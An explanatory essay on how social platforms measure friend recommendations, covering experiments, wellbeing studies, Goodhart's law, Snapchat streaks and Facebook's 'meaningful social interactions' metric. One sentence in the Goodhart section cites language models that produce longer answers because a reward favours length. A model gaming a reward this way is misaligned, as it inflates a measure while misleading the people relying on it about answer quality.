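In the simulations, the test detected a smaller share of the launch effect as the feature added more friends. One remedy is to give the same version to whole clusters of connected users. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (Liu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes giving the same version to a user and all their friends. In Trencséni's simulations, a cluster test detected most of the effect if the network had clear communities and the new friends came from the user's own community. If the new friends were random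 users, the cluster test still detected more of the effect than an ordinary test, but adding more friends reduced the detected share just as fast in both.

Cluster tests may therefore work better for friend-of-friend suggestions than for the embedding searches that Snap has added, whose top results overlap very little with friends of friends. Trencséni's networks were artificial, though, so the error on a real platform could be much larger or smaller. The simulations also measured posting, a form of engagement, so correcting the bias would give a company a better estimate of how much people post but wouldn't show whether they like their new friends.

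### What no experiment has measured

Some of these experiments measured things that people might expect from a good friendship:

| Experiment | Closest outcome to friendship quality | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Things in common | Likes and comments between new friends | Whether either person felt closer |
| Wang and colleagues | Mutual links and social interaction | Whether users trusted or valued the people they added |
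| Rajkumar and colleagues | A job at a contact's company | Whether the contact helped, or the two liked each other |
| Han and colleagues | None, only video viewing | Anything about the users' friendships |

No published experiment appears to have varied friend recommendations at random and then asked people how close, supportive or lasting their new friendships were. The claim that better friending metrics mean better friendships therefore has no public experimental support. A company may have run such an experiment privately. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, note that platforms rarely publish their A/B tests.

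Such an experiment would face interference too. If Quick Add suggests Ben to Ana and she starts spending her evenings talking to him, she may have less time for Carla. Ana might report a better friendship with Ben while Carla reports a worse one with Ana. If Carla is in the control group, her loss would lower that group's results and make the new version look even better.

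## Do more platform friends and messages make people better off?

A company could argue that friend suggestions are good for people overall because users with more friends, more messages or more time on the platform are happier, even if its metrics show little about any one friendship. These are three separate claims. Suppose suggestions lead Ana to add 20 people. She exchanges messages with two of them and spends an extra ten minutes a day watching stories from all 20. Even if the messages make her happier, the other 18 friends and the extra ten minutes may not.

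### Longer friend lists

Most studies of Facebook find that people with more friends on the site feel less lonely, although a few find the opposite. But outgoing people tend to have more friends and to be happier, so having more friends on the site may not itself reduce loneliness.

In *Facebook friends, subjective well-being, social support, and personality*, Lönnqvist and große Deters (2016) studied 153 students at the University of Arizona, who had 523 Facebook friends on average. Students with more Facebook friends tended to be happier (a correlation of 0.21) and more satisfied with their lives (0.29). The correlation between number of friends and the support students felt they could get from other people was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

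Extraversion had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of friends and 0.45 with happiness. From these figures we can work out how much of the link between friends and happiness remains among students who are equally outgoing:

(0.21 − 0.42 × 0.45) / √((1 − 0.42²) × (1 − 0.45²)) ≈ 0.03.

Students with more Facebook friends were barely happier than equally outgoing students with fewer, which is evidence against extra friends making people happier. The link between friend count and life satisfaction weakened less and was still 0.14 after the researchers adjusted for five personality traits, but this estimate was also too uncertain to count as a finding. A second study, of 187 people in Germany, also used ratings from people who knew the participants, and the links again became weak once the researchers adjusted for extraversion.

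Samples this small could miss a modest benefit. Still, the results show why a company can't conclude that longer lists help people just because users with longer lists are happier.

### Messages, and who sends them

The evidence about messages is better, because researchers followed the same people over time and matched their survey answers to Facebook's logs. *Social Capital on Facebook* (Burke, Kraut and Marlow, 2011) surveyed 415 users in July 2009 and again in March 2010. It measured social capital, the benefits people can get from their relationships. Bonding capital comes from close relationships, and its survey items include "There are several people I trust to help solve my problems." Bridging capital comes from a wide circle of acquaintances, and its items include one about hearing of new jobs.

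The researchers predicted each person's score in March from the score in July and from two months of activity on the site. These are the results for bridging capital, on a five-point scale. For the four kinds of Facebook use, the change is for an increase of roughly one standard deviation:

| | Change in bridging capital | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Friends write to the user, or like or tag their posts | +0.14 | Yes |
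| The user reads friends' posts and profiles | +0.05 | No |
| The user posts to everyone | −0.02 | No |
| The user spends more time on Facebook | −0.05 | No |
| The user moved to a new city | +0.14 | No |
| The user lost a job | −0.32 | Yes |

Burke and colleagues describe the 0.14 as the gain from each doubling of incoming communication. But they also rescaled the counts to standard deviations, so a gain of that size probably requires more than a doubling. Sending messages had no clear effect, perhaps because the recipient, rather than the sender, learns that they have someone to call on.

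Time on Facebook looked slightly helpful until the analysis included what people did there. Then only incoming communication had a clear effect. Two people who each spend an hour a day on the site may therefore benefit quite differently, depending on how much communication they receive.

None of the three kinds of activity had a clear effect on bonding capital. This matters more for friend recommendation than the positive result, because having people to trust with a problem is much closer to friendship quality than hearing about jobs. The team suggests that close friends keep in touch in many other ways, and that one reliable friend may be enough to give someone a high bonding score. The gain in bridging capital fits LinkedIn's finding that weak ties help people get jobs.

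People with weaker social skills gained more from incoming messages than others did, and also gained a little from reading friends' news. But the participants were heavy users, averaging 1.7 hours a day compared with half an hour for a random sample. The US National Science Foundation funded the study, and Marlow worked at Facebook.

A later study looked at wellbeing, which isn't the same as social capital. Burke and Kraut (2016), in *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well‐Being depends on Communication Type*, surveyed 1,910 Facebook users three times, a month apart. The users' wellbeing improved when people they were close to wrote to them, but not when friends clicked "like" or when users read posts that friends had written for everyone. A Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better* (Spice, 2016), says the participants came from 91 countries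 and that the National Science Foundation and Google funded the study. Burke worked at Facebook by 2016.

Spice compares the effect of 60 comments a month from close friends with that of getting married or having a baby. But in *Online or offline* (2016), an article for Facebook's research site, Burke and Kraut call the effects "pretty small". People who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends improved by 1% to 3% on each of four measures: life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness. Both descriptions can be right, because wellbeing changes little from month to month, and even a major event may change the average only slightly.

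Fifty comments is also a lot to expect from one new friend. If Ben became close to Ana and wrote her five a month, her life satisfaction would rise by 0.1% to 0.3%, assuming the effect is proportional.

The researchers' accounts of this panel differ on some outcomes. The Facebook article reports no change in stress, depression or negative mood, but Kraut and Burke's 2015 review, *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, reports that all three improved. The article also reports gains of 0.5% to 1.5% from acquaintances' comments, while the review finds none after adjusting for communication with close friends. Both report improvements in social support, loneliness and mood when close friends write, so that finding is safer.

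The comments may not have caused the improvement. Users' initial wellbeing did not predict how much their close friends later wrote to them, which is evidence against the idea that happier people attract more messages. But something else could have caused both the comments and the improvement. If Ana starts a job she loves, she may feel better and get many congratulatory messages in the same month.

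Kraut and Burke describe an older study that is more relevant to suggestions of strangers, a survey of 922 Americans that began in late 2000. Depression fell among people who used the internet more to talk to friends and family, and rose among those who used it more to meet new people or spend time in groups of strangers. The rise was largest for people who already had plenty of friends and support. One possible reason is that strangers took up time they would otherwise have spent with closer friends. The internet has changed a great deal since, but the study gives some reason to expect that suggesting a former colleague is better for people than suggesting a stranger.

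Talking with close friends doesn't always help either. In a 2013 study, Burke and Kraut found that it was associated with more stress among people who had lost their jobs, although for most people it was associated with less. This may be because close friends ask about the job search, or because they write most to the people who are coping worst.

Snap's metric "friends made with communication" apparently counts watching a friend's story as communication. Burke and Kraut had found that people grew very slightly closer to friends whose posts they read, but in the later study, reading posts had no measurable effect on wellbeing. A metric that counted only written messages would better indicate whether Ana benefits, and it would be better still if it separated messages from people she is close to from the rest.

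### Paying people to leave

Time on the platform is the hardest of the three to study from logs, because unhappy people may go online to feel better. *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well Being* links Facebook use with poorer wellbeing in three yearly surveys of a representative American panel. The surveys also covered real-world friendships, so the researchers could compare these with Facebook use. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to use Facebook.

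Researchers can test whether using a platform makes people better off by paying them to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that did this for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments from before the 2020 election, which used an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

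| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Improvement in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | Four weeks off, or none | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks off, or one | 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks off, or one | 0.041 standard deviations |

An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 52nd. The magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the 2020 experiments found little evidence that social media hurts its users. It also reported that eight of the 27 co-authors worked at Meta, which owns both platforms.

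That reading is fair for the average user, but an average can hide larger effects on some people. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25, though these patterns are tentative because they came from exploratory analysis. The timing also complicates the results, since leaving Facebook just before an election means avoiding many political arguments.

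In the experiments, cutting off people's access to all their Facebook friends for weeks made them feel slightly better on average. This is evidence against the claim that having hundreds of Facebook friends makes people much happier, since losing access to them should then have made people feel worse.

But the experiments can't show whether a particular friend is good for someone, because deactivating an account removes friends along with news, adverts and videos. Suppose friends on Facebook raise Ana's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, and everything else on the site lowers it by 0.11. Leaving would improve her wellbeing by 0.06, as in the 2020 experiment, even though her friends there were good for her.

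People can stay friends after one of them leaves Facebook. Ana can still phone Ben, and participants who left Facebook in the 2018 experiment spent more time socialising offline with family and friends. The experiments also compare having a Facebook account with not having one, whereas a friend suggestion changes the friend list of someone who keeps using the site. A twentieth friend on the site could be much less valuable than the first five, or much more.

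### Does coming back show that people value it?

An older and simpler reason to think platforms are good for people is that people choose to use them. Nobody makes Ana open Snapchat. If she comes back every day for a year, she presumably gets something from it, and she knows more about what her friends are worth to her than a researcher with a questionnaire. Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's choices show about what they want. On this view, retention measures value, and a friend suggestion that brings people back has done them some good.

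The deactivation experiments count against this argument, though they don't refute it. Participants had chosen to use Facebook, yet they felt slightly better when researchers paid them to stop. In the 2018 experiment, they also used it much less after the deactivation ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. A defender can answer that people value other things besides mood, and that Ana, for example, may accept a little more anxiety in order to hear that Ben has had a baby.

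*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the argument can fail even when a platform's only aim is to please its users. It compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might kindly refill the bowl when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a user has a considered self, whose preferences are the ones that count, and an impulsive self that just reacts to the next item. Suppose Ana opens a feed. Each item is worth v to her considered self while she is still interested, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Whatever else she could be doing is worth W per item. Once she loses interest she would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of making her look at one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If she visits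 at all, the average length of her session and its net value to her are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each equation is the time after she has lost interest. It makes the session longer and the value lower. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a platform that makes its feed more moreish gets these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to Ana |
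|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

Ana's engagement triples while the value she gets from a visit falls to zero, and then she quits. A platform that maximised session length would lengthen her visits until they were worth nothing to her.

Longer sessions can also make a user better off. If the feed isn't moreish at all but holds Ana's interest for longer, with q = 0.8, she again views five items on average, but the session is worth 10 to her instead of 1. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length. In the model, engagement is a good guide to value when little of the content is moreish and most of it is about equally worthwhile.

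Kleinberg and colleagues model feeds rather than friendships, and people seem to add friends less impulsively than they watch videos. But once Ana has added someone, his posts and stories appear in her feed, and she may keep watching it long after she has stopped enjoying it. A conversation with Ben is probably easier to stop than a feed because somebody has to write each message, though notifications can also bring her back to it.

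### What retention can still reveal

Platforms have a good reply based on the same model. Ana's impulsive self controls when she leaves the app, but her considered self decides whether to open it. If she keeps choosing to visit, the visits must be worth at least as much to her as the alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay.

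Suppose Ana and Ben both use the feed in the example, but Ana has better things to do, so her W is 1.5 and Ben's is 1. The platform raises moreishness from 0.5 to 0.75:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: items viewed | 3 | 0, because she stops visiting |
| Ana: net value | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ben: items viewed | 3 | 5 |
| Ben: net value | 3 | 1 |
| Average session among visitors | 3 | 5 |
| Number of visitors | 2 | 1 |

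Session length rises, so the change looks like a success by that measure. The number of visitors halves, which correctly signals a problem. Retention is the better measure here, but it misses Ben's loss, because he still visits even though he gets only a third of the value he used to. Retention can show that someone is better off staying on a platform than leaving it, but not by how much.

It also depends on how good life is off the platform, which other people can change. Suppose Ana has quit Snapchat, and then her friends start making all their weekend plans there. The feed is no better, but her evenings away from it are now worth less to her because she misses the plans, so her W falls from 1.5 to 1. A visit is now worth more than staying away, so she returns, and her retention improves because her life outside Snapchat got worse.

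Everyone in a group can be in this position at once. Ten friends might all prefer to organise their weekends by text message but stay on Snapchat because the others are there. Friend suggestions could strengthen the pressure to stay, since each person Ana adds is another whose plans she would miss by leaving.

The pressure to stay doesn't always mean the product is bad. Telephones are also useful because other people have them, and a friend whose news Ana would hate to miss may well be a good friend. But Ana chose between staying on Snapchat and leaving by herself, so her decision doesn't show whether she would be happier if the whole group left. The deactivation experiments have the same limit, because participants were paid to leave while most of their friends stayed. They still felt slightly better, although they knew they could return in a few weeks.

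Researchers at Meta have tried to get more out of return visits. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a visit can bring someone back in two ways. It may leave an itch for more, which fades quickly, or it may have been worthwhile, which has a lasting effect. In simplified form, the rate at which a user returns is

usual rate + Σ (a × e^(−bt) + c × e^(−dt)),

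where the sum runs over past visits and t is the time since each one. The first term inside the brackets is the impulsive effect and the second the considered one, so b is larger than d. If b is 1 per day and d is 0.1, then after a week the impulsive effect has shrunk to 0.1% of its original size, while the considered effect is still at 50%. A visit that makes Ana more likely to return next week was therefore probably worth something to her, and one that only makes her more likely to return tonight may not have been.

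Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a platform can separate the two effects using only data on what people viewed and when they came back. In simulations, recommendations based on the lasting effect gave users much more value than recommendations based on engagement. This is the strongest argument for using retention to measure value, but the team tested it only on synthetic data. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of what their last visit was like.

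The model also leaves out how users affect each other's visits, treating each person's as independent of everyone else's, and this omission matters more for friend recommendation. If a suggestion brings Ben back to Snapchat and he writes to Ana, she may open the app that evening just to reply, but the model could account for her visit only through her own habits and earlier sessions.

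## How does optimising a friendship metric weaken it?

In the studies that linked messages to closeness, most people were writing to each other for their own reasons. When a company tries to increase the number of messages, it may weaken that link.

The weakening of a friendship metric under optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control events. People more often quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

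The later version is too strong if it means that every target makes its measure useless. The damage depends on how the measure diverges from the goal, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. A company can pick candidates whose scores are high by luck, or so extreme that the usual relationship between score and friendship no longer holds. It can also raise the metric without affecting the friendship, and other people can game the metric for their own purposes.

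### High scores and luck

Suppose Snapchat gives each of Ana's candidates a score that reflects how good a friend they would be, plus some error:

score = quality + error.

All three are measured from the average candidate, who has a score of zero. Quality has a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 3, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), as quality does, and has nothing to do with quality. It might come from how often a candidate happens to open the app. If Ben scores 4, his expected quality is

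4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1.

On average, the other three points are due to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and argue that it affects every inexact metric.

Noise of this kind reduces the gains but doesn't eliminate them. A candidate who scores 8 has an expected quality of 2, so higher scores still get Ana better friends, but each extra point of score adds only a quarter of a point of expected quality.

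The score becomes less useful for choosing among the highest-scoring candidates, who are the ones competing for places on Ana's list. Its correlation with quality is 0.5 across all candidates, but only about 0.19 among the 2% who score above 4. These candidates have similar scores, and most of the differences in quality between them come from things the score doesn't measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on decision theory, suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a company can adjust each score for its noise. The adjustment can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose Alex scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and Ben scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5. Alex's expected quality is 1, as before, but Ben's is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33, so Ben should come first. To make this correction, Snapchat would need to know how noisy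 each score is, and it can't learn that from the scores alone.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about noise. This is reasonable, because Goodhart described a pattern that breaks down under pressure, whereas the score here was equally noisy before anybody used it.

### When a higher score means a worse friend

Quality can fall as scores rise if large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the same equation with different kinds of error. They found only a weak version of the law when errors were normally distributed. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them.

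A simpler example has the same effect. Suppose Snapchat scores pairs by how much they message, and 1% of pairs message for reasons that have little to do with friendship, such as selling a car or running a club together. Their errors have a variance of 100 instead of 3:

| Score | Expected quality if every pair has ordinary errors | Expected quality if 1% of pairs have large errors |
|---|---|---|
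| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Ordinary pairs hardly ever reach a score of 8, so about four in five of the pairs that reach it come from the unusual 1%. If a company raised its threshold from 4 to 8, its metric would improve a lot even though the resulting friendships would be worse.

One reason to prefer two-way communication to a count of messages is that a pair who exchange a thousand messages about a car add a thousand to the message count but only one to the number of pairs who communicated.

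Quality can also fall overall if raising the score has drawbacks. In the original example, each extra point of score adds 0.25 points of quality. If the unwanted notifications and lost time that come with it take away 0.1, Ana still gains 0.15. If they take away 0.3, she loses 0.05 for every point Snapchat adds to the score.

The relationship between the metric and friendship quality may change at high values of the metric, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed accurately until the wind exceeds what it was built for, then reads too low.

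LinkedIn's experiments showed a similar limit. The chance that a new connection led to a job rose up to about ten mutual connections and then fell. A model trained mostly on members with fewer than ten mutual connections would rank people higher the more they had, and would put those with 40 at the top of the list. The experiments measured jobs rather than closeness, but closeness could level off in the same way. Somebody who shares 80 friends with Ana may just add everyone at her university.

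More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this mistake, because the training data includes few people in the range where the pattern changes. *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes extreme values harder to anticipate than ordinary noise. A company can reduce the risk by capping the count of mutual connections at the highest number it has studied.

### More messages, same friendship

So far Snapchat has only chosen among existing candidates. It can also change how much people write to each other.

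Suppose pairs who exchange 10 messages a week rate their closeness at 4 out of 7 on average, and pairs who exchange 12 rate it at 4.4. Snapchat then introduces a reminder that makes every pair send 20% more messages but doesn't change how anyone feels. Pairs who used to exchange 10 messages now exchange 12, so the old pattern would put their average closeness at 4.4, but it is still 4.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no better.

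The usual check, correlating messages with closeness, doesn't detect this mistake. If every pair sends 20% more messages, the pairs who message most are still the closest, and the correlation doesn't change. A company that surveyed its users after introducing the reminder would find that its metric was still valid for comparing pairs, and might wrongly conclude that the 20% increase meant friendships had improved. To find out whether they had, it would need to ask about closeness in both groups of an A/B test.

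Some prompts may bring people closer. A reminder might lead Ana to write to Ben, and they might have a good conversation. Burke and Kraut's estimates suggest that the effect on closeness would be small, but a company shouldn't assume that it is either zero or large.

### Streaks

Snapchat's streaks give people a reason to send messages. When two friends send each other a photo or video (a "snap") on successive days, the app displays a fire symbol and the number of days. Text messages don't count, and if either person misses a day, the number goes back to zero.

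In *Research into gamification on Snapchat*, Mohanlal (2026) surveyed 300 users aged 13 to 21 and interviewed eight others for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that wants the EU to regulate gamification features. Of those surveyed, 86% actively kept streaks going. Among people with streaks, 33% had noticed that streaks affected how much they used the app, 51% would hate it if someone else broke one, and 25% had paid to restore one, at €0.99 each. Given the choice, 42% of respondents would leave streaks off.

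Some users kept up streaks with people they wouldn't otherwise write to. They might cover the camera, take a quick picture and send it, which they found a bit silly. Others sent pictures of the ceiling, or gave a friend access to their account to keep the streak alive while they were offline. One person kept some streaks going for fear that the other person would be angry "because it's such a long streak".

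But most respondents were satisfied with the time they spent on Snapchat, and people mainly wanted to keep streaks with their best friends. Many streaks grew without effort because the friends already sent each other snaps every day. Some people liked having a record of how long they had been friends. Four in five respondents were adults, so the survey is weaker evidence about younger teenagers, and people can only roughly estimate what affects their own phone use.

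Streak length may be a poor measure of closeness. In November 2022, 156 Snapchat users at two American universities answered questions about the person with whom they had their longest streak. Streak length had almost no correlation with how close they felt to that person (0.05). But users tended to feel less close if a larger share of their snaps were empty ones sent just to keep the streak going (−0.30). Most of these people were close friends, partners or relatives, so there was little variation in closeness for streak length to predict. The survey also can't show whether empty snaps weaken a friendship or people send them because it is already weak.

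Streaks cause a particular problem for measures of regular contact, which otherwise look better than message counts. Suppose Ana and a classmate she barely knows keep a streak for 60 days by sending each other one picture of the ceiling a day, while Ana and Ben write to each other on six Sundays:

| | Classmate | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and snaps | 120 | 12 |
| Days with contact | 60 | 6 |
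| Share sent by Ana | 50% | 50% |
| Separate bursts of contact | 1 | 6 |

The classmate scores higher than Ben on messages and days with contact, and the same for balance. Ben scores higher only on the number of bursts, because a picture sent at the same time every day counts as one very long burst under Ureña-Carrion and colleagues' 26-hour rule. But if Snapchat began to reward bursts, it could design a feature that produced those too.

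Snapchat also shows users how they rank with their friends. Two people who send each other more snaps than they send anyone else get a yellow heart, which turns red after two weeks and pink after two months. One of Mohanlal's interviewees said she would be sad if her friend began to send more snaps to her own sister, because they would lose their two months. The measure can affect the friendship itself, because losing the heart could make the interviewee think her friend's feelings about her had changed even if they hadn't.

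### Snap's defence

In 2019, Snap executives responded to criticism of streaks by telling a committee of British MPs that they would "revisit" the feature, the technology news site DIGIT reported. Snapchat still had streaks in August 2026, when Pennsylvania's attorney general sued Snap under the state's consumer protection law. *Pennsylvania sues Snap over Snapchat's teen age rating* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint names streaks, endless scrolling and a paid feature that ranks a user's eight closest friends as planets. Snap said the allegations fundamentally misrepresent its platform.

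Snap's broader defence is that it built Snapchat for people who already know each other. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with Snap 24th March 2026* (2026) records a briefing in which Snap described the app as an alternative to places where people "chase likes and friends". Friend lists are private, friends' stories have no public like counts, and two people must accept each other before they can message directly. In the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Snap responded*, a reply to a report on addictive design, Snap says its goal is to help people communicate with close friends and family.

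These protections limit public competition for popularity, but they do little about the pressure that Mohanlal's respondents described, because a streak is private, between two people who have already accepted each other. A better defence of streaks is that they can give friends an easy way to stay in touch. Ben learns nothing about Ana's life from a picture of the ceiling, but it might lead him to ask how she is.

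Snap could help settle the question by publishing what it knows. In *Measuring Risk II*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared Snap's 2025 risk assessment for the EU with documents from American lawsuits. They concluded that the company has extensive data on how people use and experience its app, but that the assessment doesn't provide the evidence needed to judge whether Snap's safeguards work.

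### When prompted messages become training data

Streaks could also affect whom Snapchat recommends. Its friend recommendation model has used a graph of recent interactions, and some users send snaps only to keep a streak. If those snaps count as interactions, the graph will show an active relationship between a user and someone they would otherwise ignore.

Suppose Ana exchanges snaps with 15 people in a month, five of them only to keep up streaks. If the system weighted every link equally, a third of the suggestions it found through her contacts would be friends of those five. Ana adds one of the suggested people, starts a streak with him, and sends him pictures of the ceiling to keep it going. Snapchat records a new friendship with communication, so the suggestion looks like a success, and the next model learns to make more suggestions like it.

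This loop is an inference, and no public source documents it. Snap may exclude streak snaps or give them less weight, and the loop would be weak if most streaks are between best friends, as Mohanlal's survey suggests. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest on theoretical grounds that the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which the highest scores go with lower quality, may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the environment it works in. A company that tests its model only on old data could miss this, because those data predate the model's effect on people's behaviour.

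### Who is doing the optimising?

A recommendation model, a product team, an ordinary user and a spammer can all raise the same metric, and a company needs to respond to each differently.

The model can only choose whom to suggest. It can favour lucky or extreme scores, which a company can partly correct with better estimates. A product team can also change what users do after they become friends. *Facebook Is Testing Yet Another Copycat Snapchat Feature* (Meyer, 2017) reported that Facebook was testing its own streak feature in Messenger. Such a feature can increase the number of messages without any change to the model.

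Product teams can also weaken the metric by using it to choose which changes to launch. Suppose a team tries 20 changes and launches the one that increases communication most. If only three help people find closer friends, and the other 17 work through reminders, badges or bigger buttons, the team will probably launch one of the 17. This can happen even if the team means well, because it trusts the metric.

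Ordinary users have their own targets, such as a long friend list, and pursuing them can change a platform's numbers. Suppose that 99 users each make one friend in a week, and another sends requests to 500 strangers because he wants a bigger audience. If 17% accept, as in the experiment on displaying things in common, he makes 85 friends. That one user raises the average for all 100 from 1 to 1.84.

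A company can guard against this by also counting how many people made at least one friend. VK reported both figures for its live test, and they work out to about 4% more recommended friends added per person who added any. Some of that increase may have come from people who collect friends, and some from people who found two old classmates instead of one.

Snapchat rewards users for sending a picture every day, so some send pictures of the ceiling, which is always there to photograph. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities wanted fewer snakes and paid for dead cobras. People in the story began to breed cobras because that was easier than hunting them.

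Spammers are the hardest to deal with because they game the metric deliberately. A hypothetical spammer sends 1,000 requests, and 50 are accepted, mostly by people like Alex who accept almost everyone. He now has mutual friends with those 50 people's other friends, so a friends-of-friends search can recommend him to them. If the mutual friends make him look familiar and his acceptance rate rises from 5% to 15%, his next 1,000 requests bring him 150 friends. The platform may record all 200 as successful friendships, and if he runs a program that starts conversations, some will also count as two-way communication.

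Manheim and Garrabrant describe how someone can exploit a metric by finding the part of it that has nothing to do with the goal. If a friending score rewards both friendship and willingness to accept requests, spammers can ignore friendship and look for people willing to accept. When the company corrects that weakness, they can look for another, whereas random error in a score never adapts to a correction. People looking for someone to exploit can use the same method, and the results for the person who accepts are much worse.

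### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented attempt to turn social value into a metric comes from Facebook's News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see. It ranked posts, not friend suggestions. In January 2018, Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that Facebook would prioritise posts that led to conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable.

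Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, obtained internal documents about the change for the Wall Street Journal. Facebook had another motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually leave. The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave points for what people did with a post:

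| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or an RSVP | 30 |

The company then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before that adjustment, a photo of Ana's new flat with 150 likes and two significant comments would earn 210 points. A post that got 20 likes and started an argument with ten significant comments would earn 320, because the metric did not distinguish hostile exchanges from warm ones.

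The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances, so paying attention to who people's friends were seems to have been a good idea.

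But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. The researchers also found that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because it brought comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". Peretti had a business reason to complain, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously. Nieman Lab (2021) adds that the ranking undermined the company's moderators by spreading the toxic posts they were trying to control.

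Staff proposed several fixes. One was to stop the system from favouring posts that it expected to be reshared in long chains. Facebook made this change for posts about health and civic matters in 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But Stepanov wrote in a memo on the meeting: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

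By then, Facebook had evidence that MSI was not measuring what it was meant to measure, but still used it to decide which corrections to make. Correcting for a flawed metric will often lower that metric, because the correction removes some of the activity that the metric wrongly rewards. A company that refuses every correction that lowers the metric will therefore keep the flaw.

Facebook (now Meta) disputed the wider accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such exploitation. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares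 on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

The documents support Backstrom's point about exploitation more than they support any claim about society as a whole. They are good evidence that some publishers and political parties changed what they posted, but most of that evidence comes from complaints and internal analyses, which can't show how much angrier Facebook made its users.

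Friend recommendation should be less exposed to this problem. Publishers watched their traffic every day and could rewrite a headline within minutes to suit the ranking, while most of the people Snapchat suggests to Ana don't know or care how it ranks them. Spammers do care, and can change a profile as easily as a publisher can change a headline.

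## What happens when a harmful contact counts as a success?

Suppose a platform suggests a 15-year-old to an adult who means to exploit teenagers. The adult sends a request, and the teenager accepts and writes back. The suggestion has passed every step of the friending funnel, and the exchange looks the same in the platform's data as Ana's conversation with Ben.

Stricter measures of communication don't solve this problem, because communication with a harmful contact can also be regular and balanced. Even a survey might miss the harm, since a teenager who is being deceived may sincerely describe the other person as close and trustworthy. Counting this contact as a success is a worse error than counting a polite acquaintance as a friend, because it records serious harm as a benefit instead of only exaggerating a small benefit.

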